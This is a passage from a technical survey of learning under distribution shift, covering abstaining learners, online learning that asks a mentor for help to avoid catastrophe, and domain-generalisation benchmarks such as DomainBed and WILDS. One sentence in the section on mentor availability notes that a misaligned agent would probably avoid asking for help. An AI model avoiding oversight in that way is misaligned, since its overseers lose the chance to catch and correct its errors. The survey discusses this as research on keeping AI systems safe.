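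The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all target inputs, not as a share of those the learner answers. If ε is 5% and the learner answers only 10% of the target, up to half of its answers could be wrong. The learner can also concentrate its refusals on particular groups. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven refusals can do harm, and that collecting more representative training data is sometimes better. In TDS learning, the learner can reject the entire target. Completeness guarantees acceptance only when there is no shift, and Goel and colleagues point out that earlier efficient algorithms could reject a target because of a shift much smaller than ε. Their own algorithms tolerate a total variation distance of order ε, which is still small.

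Unlike an ordinary classifier, a PQ learner can refuse inputs, and the user can count its refusals on the target without any labels. If a PQ learner with ε = 5% refuses 3% of target inputs, the user knows, with high confidence, that it answers at least 92% of them correctly. This guarantee doesn't require the source and target inputs to be similar, but it does require both to share a labelling rule from the class. The learner can't check this by refusing inputs. If the two don't share such a rule, the learner may answer every target input and be wrong about most of them.

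The harm done by abstaining depends on what happens next. A spam filter can leave a doubtful message in the inbox, but a hospital still has to diagnose the patient when its model abstains. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) therefore treats abstention as a point where a system can hand control to an expert.

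## Asking for labels during deployment

An expert who takes over a case also supplies a label that the learner can use on later cases. A learner with an expert on call may therefore need no target data in advance. As each input arrives, the learner has to decide whether to ask the expert or act on its own, and the input distribution may change at any time during deployment.

### Regret and the Littlestone dimension

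*Online learning* is the part of learning theory that deals with inputs arriving one at a time. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input, gives an answer and then sees the correct one. There is no separate training period, so the learner is evaluated on every answer. The inputs need not follow a fixed distribution. In the hardest version, an adversary picks each one after seeing the learner's previous answers.

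The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in H on the same inputs. The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that regret per round approaches zero.

An adversary can make even thresholds hard to learn. In the running example, the adversary could start with the input 1.5 and declare the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. This rules out half the possible thresholds. The adversary can then repeat this forever, each time presenting the middle of the remaining range. Halving the range helped the learner when it could choose the inputs, but here the learner makes a mistake each time the range is halved.

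The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any deterministic learner while some rule in the class still fits every label. Thresholds on an interval have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1. With only 1,024 possible thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is 10. When it is finite, regret can grow more slowly than T whatever the inputs.

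A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary has to choose a *σ-smooth* distribution for each input instead of the input itself. A distribution is σ-smooth if no region is more than 1/σ times as probable as under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. With a uniform baseline on [0,2], the source and target in the running example are both σ-smooth for σ = 1/2. The adversary can therefore switch between them at any moment, but it can't keep choosing the exact midpoint of the remaining range.

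### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner can have low regret per round and still make many mistakes. If regret after T rounds is about √T, then over a million rounds the learner can make 1,000 more mistakes than the best rule. That would be excellent for a spam filter. But if each mistake had a 1% chance of killing someone, the chance that none of those 1,000 caused a death would be about 0.004%.

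Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore change the objective from the sum of the payoffs to their product. Each payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y on input x avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a sum of 999 out of a possible 1,000, but its probability of avoiding catastrophe is 0.37.

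The learner can ask a mentor, who follows a fixed rule m and shows what they would do with the current input before the learner acts. The learner never observes payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. Its regret is

(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs)

Plaut, Zhu and Russell require this total, not just the average per round, to approach zero as T grows. They also require the learner to become self-sufficient, meaning that the fraction of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

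The learner needs some way to apply advice to inputs it hasn't asked about. Their assumption, *local generalisation*, is that for some number L and all inputs x and x′,

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance from x to x′)

Following the mentor's advice for x′ when the input is really x adds little risk if the two inputs are close. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, doing so adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk in that round.

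### Rare questions are not enough in general

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a learner whose query rate approaches zero can have regret approaching 1, the worst possible value, even with a perfect mentor and local generalisation. In that case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

Suppose L is 1, inputs are uniform on [0,1], and the learner asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. Suppose also that the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to 1 − 1/20,000 in the middle, which is the steepest fall that local generalisation allows. An answer in one section gives no information about the others.

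At least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the learner guesses wrongly in about half of them. It therefore makes about 450,000 mistakes, each of which reduces the payoff by 1/40,000 on average. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections matters. With 1,000 sections, the learner could ask once in each. With a million, each mistake would do so little harm that the learner would survive 88% of the time. But whenever the query rate approaches zero, the number of sections can be chosen to be much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than T.

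This example has no distribution shift, and the theorem holds even if the learner knows L and every future input. The problem is hard because the mentor's rule can follow any pattern across the sections, so the class of possible rules has infinite VC dimension over all T.

### When to ask

If the mentor's rule belongs to a simpler class that the learner knows, the learner can succeed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm first replaces the class by a finite set of rules that approximates it, and gives each rule a weight. In every round it does the following:

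1. With a small probability p, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
2. Choose a rule, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor, and see which action it proposes.
3. Look through the advice recorded in step 4 for an input within distance r where the mentor chose this same action. If there is one, take the action.
4. Otherwise ask the mentor, follow the advice and record it.

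The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. When the learner makes a mistake, the mentor must have recommended the action it took for some input within distance r of the current one, so by local generalisation the mistake adds at most L·r to the risk. M mistakes therefore add at most M·L·r.

With one feature and a million rounds, the algorithm sets r to 0.0001 and p to 10%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, so the added risk is about 0.01·L. With 10^12 rounds, it sets r to 10^(−8) and p to 1%. It then makes about 10,000 mistakes, but the added risk falls to about 0.0001·L. The accumulated risk never goes down within a single run. Total regret is smaller for longer runs because the algorithm uses a stricter distance check from the start.

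The theorem covers two cases: the class has a finite VC dimension d and the inputs are σ-smooth, or it has a finite Littlestone dimension d and the inputs can be anything. With n features and two actions, the bounds in the smooth case are of order

regret: (d·L/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ( (d/σ)·log T + Dⁿ )

where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs. Regret and query rate both approach zero, but very slowly when there are many features, because the learner needs advice near every kind of input it meets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the query bound to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with slightly slower progress on regret. The table shows how many rounds it takes for each bound on the query rate to fall to 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

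| Features (n) | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 10^42 | 10^22 |

A system handling a billion inputs a day would take about 27 billion years to reach 10^22 inputs. These are worst-case bounds for a learner that starts with no data. The 2025 paper notes that an initial dataset would remove the need to cover the whole space with questions.

Local generalisation can make up for the infinite Littlestone dimension of thresholds. Suppose a wrong answer on input x adds a risk of L·|x − t|, so mistakes near the threshold t are nearly harmless. A second algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell divides the line into short intervals, requests one label in each interval it encounters, and reuses that label there. After using an interval a set number of times, it splits the interval in two and requests a label in whichever half has none yet.

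Only an interval that contains t can produce mistakes, and each split halves the risk those mistakes can add. With a million rounds, inputs spread over a length of 1, and initial intervals about 1/31,600 long, the learner asks for a label in at most 16% of rounds and adds at most 0.002·L to the total risk. These bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, including the adversary's halving sequence. It is an open question whether similar bounds are possible for every class of finite VC dimension.

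### The mentor, the distance and the class

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a poor mentor makes it worthless. Even a mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999999 in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a million rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to deploy the system if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for the application.

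The mentor must also be available. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, proposes that when humans are slow to respond, the agent should do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. This works for a robot in a warehouse but not for a car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at speed. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its designers didn't intend, would probably avoid asking for help, and presents the method as part of training an agent to be cooperative, not as a way to detect an uncooperative one.

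The most demanding assumption is that the learner can find the distance from an input to the nearest recorded advice, though it doesn't need to be given L or a way to represent inputs as points in space. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would violate local generalisation. A suitable distance would have to place the two spots far apart, which requires knowing about the jump.

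Plaut describes an experiment showing that existing detectors can miss a change that matters. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert and compared several rules for when to do so.

The two best rules were to ask when the agent gave no action a high probability and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Two detection methods that were more elaborate did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels. Plaut suggests this is because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually face. Asking at a fixed rate worked because running to the wall did the agent no harm, so it had time to ask later. This rule would not help if the first mistake were fatal.

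Some assumption about the harm from mistakes is unavoidable. Suppose any mistake causes a catastrophe, and the mentor chooses action 1 in one of 31,600 equal sections of the line and action 0 everywhere else. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has about a 3% chance of finding that section, and in a million rounds about 32 inputs fall in it. A learner that hasn't found the section fails on those inputs if it never tries action 1, and if it guesses where to try action 1, it almost certainly guesses wrong. The class of intervals has VC dimension 2 and the inputs are uniform, so a simple class is not enough without local generalisation.

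Finally, the learner has to know a class of rules that contains the mentor's and be able to compute with it. With d = 10 in the earlier million-round example, the finite approximation could contain about 10^56 rules, each with a weight to update. Neither paper offers its algorithm for practical use.

### Never guessing

*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduces a stricter model, KWIK, that forbids mistakes altogether. The learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer. The learner succeeds if the number of "I don't know" replies stays within a bound. Li, Littman and Walsh designed KWIK for problems such as reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect which examples it sees next.

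*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes KWIK as a strict restriction of the ordinary model, in which the learner always answers and theorists count its mistakes. The difference can be large. Suppose all but one of 1,000 inputs have label 0. A learner that may make mistakes can answer 0 every time and be wrong only once. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" 999 times, because each new input could be the exception.

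Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner falls between these models. It may guess, but only where the mentor's advice on a nearby input limits the damage from a wrong answer. The KWIK learner's 999 questions are necessary for safety if a wrong answer on the exceptional input is fatal, but mostly wasted if it is only inconvenient.

### Actions with lasting effects

The models so far evaluate each action only on the learner's current input. But an action can also change later inputs, as when a car turns onto the wrong road. In a problem that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one of two initial actions leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0. The learner has no information about which is which. As in the impossibility proofs for unlabelled data, whichever action it chooses is wrong in one of two problems that look identical.

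Many guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or will be reset. Others measure regret against a good policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards, so choosing Hell gives a regret of T − 1.

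They prove that an algorithm of the same kind keeps both this regret and the number of queries to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors. Local generalisation must now apply to the probabilities of what happens next, so that borrowing advice from a nearby situation changes them only slightly. If these changes add up to δ over the run, the agent's situations remain distributed almost like the mentor's, and it loses at most about δ·T in reward by ending up in worse ones. A learner that keeps its total risk near zero therefore also earns nearly as much as the mentor, even though it never observes a reward.

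*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reached related guarantees earlier, without using a distance. It gives the agent a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The agent acts on one hypothesis at a time and drops hypotheses as they become improbable. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the intended action, the agent lets the advisor decide.

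The advisor must never take an action that does permanent damage, and must have some chance of taking the best action in each situation. The agent can then approach the best possible performance, even if the advisor is usually mediocre. However, the regret bound contains a factor of at least N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. If we ignore constants, the bound for 100 hypotheses is uninformative unless the agent plans over more than about 10^12 rounds.

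Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds. Their agent takes the most probable worlds that together cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It tends to call the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do noticeably better than that worst case. The probability of calling approaches zero, and the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's.

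They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. For example, if no one has ever released a certain toxin, the agent probably won't either, even if its designers never thought of the toxin. This protection ends once the mentor has caused the event. The agent also can't, in general, compute its beliefs in a reasonable time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues place its reward guarantee among those that start the comparison from the agent's own position.

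### Average error and costly errors in AI alignment

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the same distinction to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Continuing to train a system on the inputs it meets in use reduces distribution shift, but the regret bound for this online training limits only the average, so single errors remain possible. The agenda makes a similar point about supervision methods that can guarantee a property such as honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases.

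With ε at 0.1%, a million actions can include 1,000 errors. If each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The risk could be far higher, because a limit on the average error rate does not limit which actions go wrong, and errors may be concentrated in the unfamiliar situations where the most is at stake.

If any error would be a disaster, keeping the risk of disaster below 1% over a million actions requires an error rate of about 1 in 100 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require about 300 million error-free test cases, drawn at random from the conditions the system will face.

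UK AISI asks whether something like online training could work on candidate actions, before the system carries one out. It also asks how a system could decline risky cases without depriving its overseer of the most informative examples. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's theorem partly answers the first question, because their learner gets advice before it acts and the theorem limits the harm from each mistake. But the theorem requires harm to grow gradually with distance. A command that deletes a test database may differ by only one word from a command that deletes the live one, and a distance measure that placed them far apart because of the danger would already contain much of the knowledge the learner lacks.

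A human who reviews candidate actions also has a harder job than Plaut, Zhu and Russell's mentor, who only has to act safely. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who would never cause a disaster by accident may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. For some tasks, nobody can reliably judge the candidate actions.

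## Benchmark tests without target labels

Researchers use benchmarks to test how well a model performs under a particular shift. A benchmark is a collection of labelled datasets, each divided into domains. Researchers train the model on some of a dataset's domains and test it on another, whose labels they are supposed to use only for scoring.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 because researchers had been comparing domain generalisation methods on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. It has seven image datasets with three to six domains each. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations. Another contains the coloured digits described earlier, where the link between colour and label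 reverses in one domain.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ordinary training, which pools the source domains, with eight specialised methods, including IRM and DANN. For each method and each hidden domain, it tried 20 random choices of *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. It repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

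Ordinary training had an average target accuracy of 67.0%, and the specialised methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspected that this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, which trains the network on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image. Some of the specialised methods might also improve with the same care, so they did not conclude that those methods were useless.

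### Choosing a model without target labels

Those averages depend on how the developer picks one of the 20 trained networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three methods. The first uses held-out examples from the source domains, which suits cases where the target resembles those domains. The second holds out each source domain in turn and picks the hyperparameters that work best on the held-out domains, which suits cases where all the domains are draws from one distribution. The third uses labels from the target itself. They included it to see how much the choice of network matters, but did not consider it a valid test.

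| Labels used to choose the network | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source examples | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Held-out source domains | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target examples | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Holding out whole domains did worse, even though it seems closer to testing on a new domain. For ordinary training, about four fifths of the drop in performance comes from the coloured digits. That dataset has only two source domains at a time, so holding one out leaves a single domain to train on, and the network can't learn that colour is unreliable.

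When hyperparameters were chosen using target labels, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) beat ordinary training by almost 12 points on the coloured digits. Its lead fell to about 2 points when they were chosen using held-out source domains, and disappeared with held-out source examples. IRM had evidently produced some networks that relied less on colour, but selection with source labels did not reliably find them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters. If a published accuracy depends on target labels at this step, it is not evidence about learning without them.

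### Comparisons since 2020

Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary training is hard to beat. *ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning of ordinary training and gained nearly 1% over earlier methods on five DomainBed datasets. Adding some of those methods to the improved baseline gained another 0.5%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies with similar findings and calls the success of pooling a persistent puzzle. The lower bounds on average error described earlier offer one explanation.

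Some recent methods have larger leads. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best method on PACS reaches 87.3%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. But ordinary training reached 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, so a weak baseline may account for more than half of this lead. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that newer methods also often start from networks with stronger pretraining, so it's unclear whether the method or the pretraining produces the gain.

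Rerunning methods can change which one scores higher. CORAL matches the averages and covariances of a network's features across domains. Its published score on Terra Incognita is 47.6%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated both, CORAL scored 41.6% and ordinary training 49.0%. A lead of one or two points on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

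The differences may be small because the datasets have too few domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, generated up to 192 versions of the coloured digits, each with its own link between colour and label, and tested on a version with no link. The accuracy of ordinary training rose from 67.0% with four source domains to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. The maximum is 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. IRM's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

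This is encouraging, but the setting favours pooling. The link between colour and label was equally likely to point either way, so with enough domains it averaged out in the pooled data. Pooling data from more hospitals will not remove a misleading pattern that nearly all of them share.

### WILDS and unlabelled target data

The WILDS benchmark, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, uses ten datasets from practical applications, such as finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital or classifying land use in later satellite images. These are more realistic shifts to prepare for than a change from photographs to sketches. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets.

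The developers tested three kinds of method. Some, such as DANN and CORAL, make the network's representations of source and target inputs similar. *Self-training* methods train a network on its own predictions for the unlabelled inputs. *Self-supervised* methods first train the network on an artificial task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words, then train it on the labelled source data. The developers chose hyperparameters using labels from separate validation domains rather than target labels.

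| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Best method using unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital (accuracy) | 82.0% | 91.4% |
| Land use in later years (accuracy in the worst region) | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| Animal species at new cameras (F1 score) | 32.2 | 32.1 |
| Wealth in new countries (worst-case correlation) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads in new fields (accuracy) | 50.5% | 49.3% |
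| Activity of new kinds of molecule (average precision) | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Toxic comments (accuracy for the worst group) | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| Reviews by new users (accuracy at the 10th percentile) | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Only the first two tasks show a clear gain. Even there, the result depended on the method, since DANN lowered accuracy on the tumour task to 68.4%. For the animal photographs and the comments, the unlabelled data came from domains other than the target, which may partly explain why it didn't help. But no method improved on ordinary training in four other tasks that had unlabelled target inputs. Most of the methods had beaten ordinary training on a standard photograph-to-sketch test, so success on one kind of shift did not carry over to others.

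On the tumour task, data augmentation alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without any data from the new hospital. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and the augmentation varied the colours at random, which happened to cover much of the difference between hospitals. Here an assumption about how hospitals differ took the place of target data. Data augmentation had no effect on the wealth estimates.

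Sagawa and colleagues also trained some models with the true labels of inputs that the other methods used unlabelled. On the satellite task, accuracy in the worst region rose to 58.7%. The best method without these labels gained 3 points from the same images, about an eighth of the gain with labels. On the two text tasks, the labels added only 2 or 3 points, so a lack of labels isn't always the main problem.

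*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that several adaptation methods do worse than ordinary training when the source data contain misleading correlations and target inputs are scarce. Matching the source and target distributions can preserve a photograph's background as easily as the animal in it, and self-training can repeat the network's mistakes. The paper's method beats ordinary training by 38.9% on a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits. Large gains are possible without target labels when a method's assumptions fit the shift between source and target.

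### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Specialised methods rarely help much, but target accuracy is often surprisingly predictable from source accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on pairs of source and target datasets. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy using a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that much probability below it. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2.

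For many pairs of source and target datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. When the source was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the target was a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in target accuracy. For the satellite images in WILDS, it accounted for 98.4%. Larger networks, longer training and more source data moved a model only along the line. Models still lost accuracy on the target, but of any two models, the one that was better on the source was nearly always better on the target too. This helps explain why choosing models by source accuracy worked fairly well in DomainBed.

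No theorem in the earlier sections guarantees such a line. Miller and colleagues show how one can arise in a simple model. The inputs with each label form a round normal cloud in D dimensions, and the two clouds have centres μ and −μ. On the target, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor α, the spread σ of each cloud changes by a factor γ, and each centre also moves by an amount β in a random direction, with opposite signs for the two labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, a linear classifier trained on the source then satisfies

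| probit(target accuracy) − (α/γ) · probit(source accuracy) | ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/D)

The classifier's accuracy depends only on how the clouds are distributed along the direction perpendicular to its boundary. In a space with many dimensions, a random movement is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so it hardly affects the accuracy. Only the shrinking and spreading matter, and they affect all classifiers alike.

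Suppose α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1. The line predicts a target accuracy of about 87.5% for a classifier with 95% source accuracy. At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.004 in 100,000 dimensions, so the prediction is nearly exact. In ten dimensions, the right-hand side is 0.43, and the target accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

The result requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knew the classifier could choose a direction that hurt it, and the linear pattern would disappear. The impossibility proofs rely on this kind of freedom, because in them the target's labels are chosen to exploit the learner's weaknesses. Nobody chose the new version of CIFAR-10 to defeat particular networks, so a regular pattern on such targets is compatible with the proofs. But the pattern doesn't guarantee accuracy on a target where the direction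 of the shift happens to match what the model relies on.

Miller and colleagues also tested their model's prediction that the line would hold better if the noise added to the target images varied in the same directions as the images. On CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 44% of the variation with ordinary random noise and 93% with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

### When the relation disappears or reverses

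The linear relationship between source and target accuracy does not hold on the tumour slides. Models with a source accuracy of about 95% had target accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%, so source accuracy is almost useless for choosing between them.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same dataset more closely. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, retrained the last layer of each one many times, and recorded the accuracy after one to ten passes through the data. For most of the ten networks, more training raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy. This inverse relation was much clearer when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. They also found it to some extent on four of five other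 datasets.

Earlier studies missed the downward slopes between source and target accuracy partly because of which models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only models with ten passes of training and put all ten groups on one plot, the slopes vanished, leaving a column of models with similar source accuracy but widely different target accuracy. Selecting models by source accuracy can also hide the slopes, because it discards the models that do best on the target before anyone tests them.

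A reversal needs something that helps on the source and harms on the target, such as the background in the earlier example of cows and camels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe another cause, wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features. To fit a wrong label exactly, a classifier has to use details that have nothing to do with the task. The weight on each detail may be tiny, but the weights can add up. If a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 400 irrelevant features, and each feature moves by one unit in the unfavourable direction, the score falls by 4, which changes the answer for every input whose score was between 0 and 4.

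They tested this on satellite images with an artificial link between region and label, and gave many training images wrong labels. Among more than 400 training runs, the models that fitted every wrong label showed the reversal. Models trained on clean labels did not, and neither did models whose training stopped before they fitted all the wrong labels. In a simulation with wrong labels, more source data raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. In these datasets, a misleading correlation didn't produce the reversal without wrong labels, but Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding any, so added wrong labels can't be the only cause.

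Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks make reversals look rarer than they are in practice, because the shifts in these benchmarks do not include harmful changes in misleading correlations. On this view, ordinary training succeeds partly because of which tests researchers chose. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an average can conceal a reversal within a single target.

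Suppose a model with higher source accuracy raises target accuracy from 70% to 90% on three fifths of the examples and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the rest. Average target accuracy still rises, from 66% to 74%, which hides the decline. A search for groups of target examples on which models with higher source accuracy do worse found them in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up over half the target examples. Because the search looks for these reversals, it will tend to exaggerate them, but the groups also had recognisable content in common, which chance alone would not produce.

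### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

A developer who can't tell whether the line holds might try to estimate a model's target accuracy from unlabelled inputs. A neural network usually attaches a confidence to each answer, and the simplest estimate is the average confidence. But networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which uses confidence only to rank answers:

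1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out source examples.
2. Find the confidence level that this fraction of the source examples falls below.
3. Estimate the target error as the fraction of target inputs below the same level.

If the model is wrong on 10% of source examples, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of source examples, then the cut-off is 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25% of target inputs, the estimated target error is 25%.

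The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after both methods adjusted the confidences using source data. In the last three rows, the categories stay the same but the target may contain new types within them, as if a network had to recognise dogs of breeds it had never seen.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
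| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Reviews by new users | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same types | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new types | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new types | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC estimates accuracy much better than average confidence does, and on several shifts its estimates are close enough to be useful. But they are least accurate on new types, where a developer would most want a warning. With a few hundred randomly chosen target labels, a developer could measure accuracy to within five points on any of these shifts.

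The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues, described earlier, implies that no estimator can be right under every kind of shift. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. Half the patients at the source hospital are ill, so the test is wrong for 15% of patients there. At the target hospital, 27% of patients test positive. If a given result still implies the same probability of illness, as covariate shift requires, the test is wrong for 13% of target patients. If illness is rarer there but has the same symptoms, only 10% of patients are ill, and the test is wrong for 19%. The source data and the target's test results are identical in both cases, so no estimator can be right in both.

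ATC assumes that the cut-off from the source also gives the right error rate on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one, however strongly the misleading feature is linked to the label. But ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values on the target.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses several networks instead of one, because a developer can measure how often two networks agree on the target without labels. When target accuracy plotted against source accuracy follows a line, target agreement plotted against source agreement usually follows one with nearly the same slope and intercept. The developer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. If the agreement rates don't form a line, the developer knows not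 to trust the estimate. This check doesn't catch every failure, because if every target label were reversed, the networks would agree exactly as often as before, and the estimate would be badly wrong.

Newer estimators try to use more evidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier estimators become unreliable under shift because they rely only on the model under test, and it adds a second, more broadly trained model. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an estimator to predict performance on new data and aims to give a range with a stated probability of containing the true figure. These additions can improve typical estimates, but Garg and colleagues' argument still applies because a second model also lacks the target's labels.

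### A few domains, chosen by people

A benchmark directly measures how well a model does on the benchmark's own targets. The result applies elsewhere only if the new shift resembles those in the benchmark, which researchers chose partly because the data were available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after training only on photographs, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

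Some shifts in benchmarks are also milder than they look. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out in *Are All Unseen Data Out-of-Distribution?* (2023) that a new domain may be close to a mixture of the source domains, in which case ordinary learning theory nearly applies. They trained networks to tell birds from cats in upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees. More source data steadily reduced the error on targets with small rotations, but the error on targets with large rotations stayed high and sometimes rose. Results from a benchmark made up mostly of mild shifts would therefore wrongly suggest that more source data generally helps.

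The number of domains in a benchmark limits what it can show, even if the domains are typical. The tumour dataset has 85,000 labelled test images, enough to measure accuracy at the target hospital very precisely, but they all come from that one hospital. If a model did well at four hospitals drawn at random, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would do well at more than 47% of hospitals. To conclude with the same confidence that it would do well at more than 95% of hospitals, the developer would need it to succeed at all of 59 randomly drawn hospitals. None of DomainBed's datasets has more than six domains, and nobody drew them at random.

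## Experiments that add a few target labels

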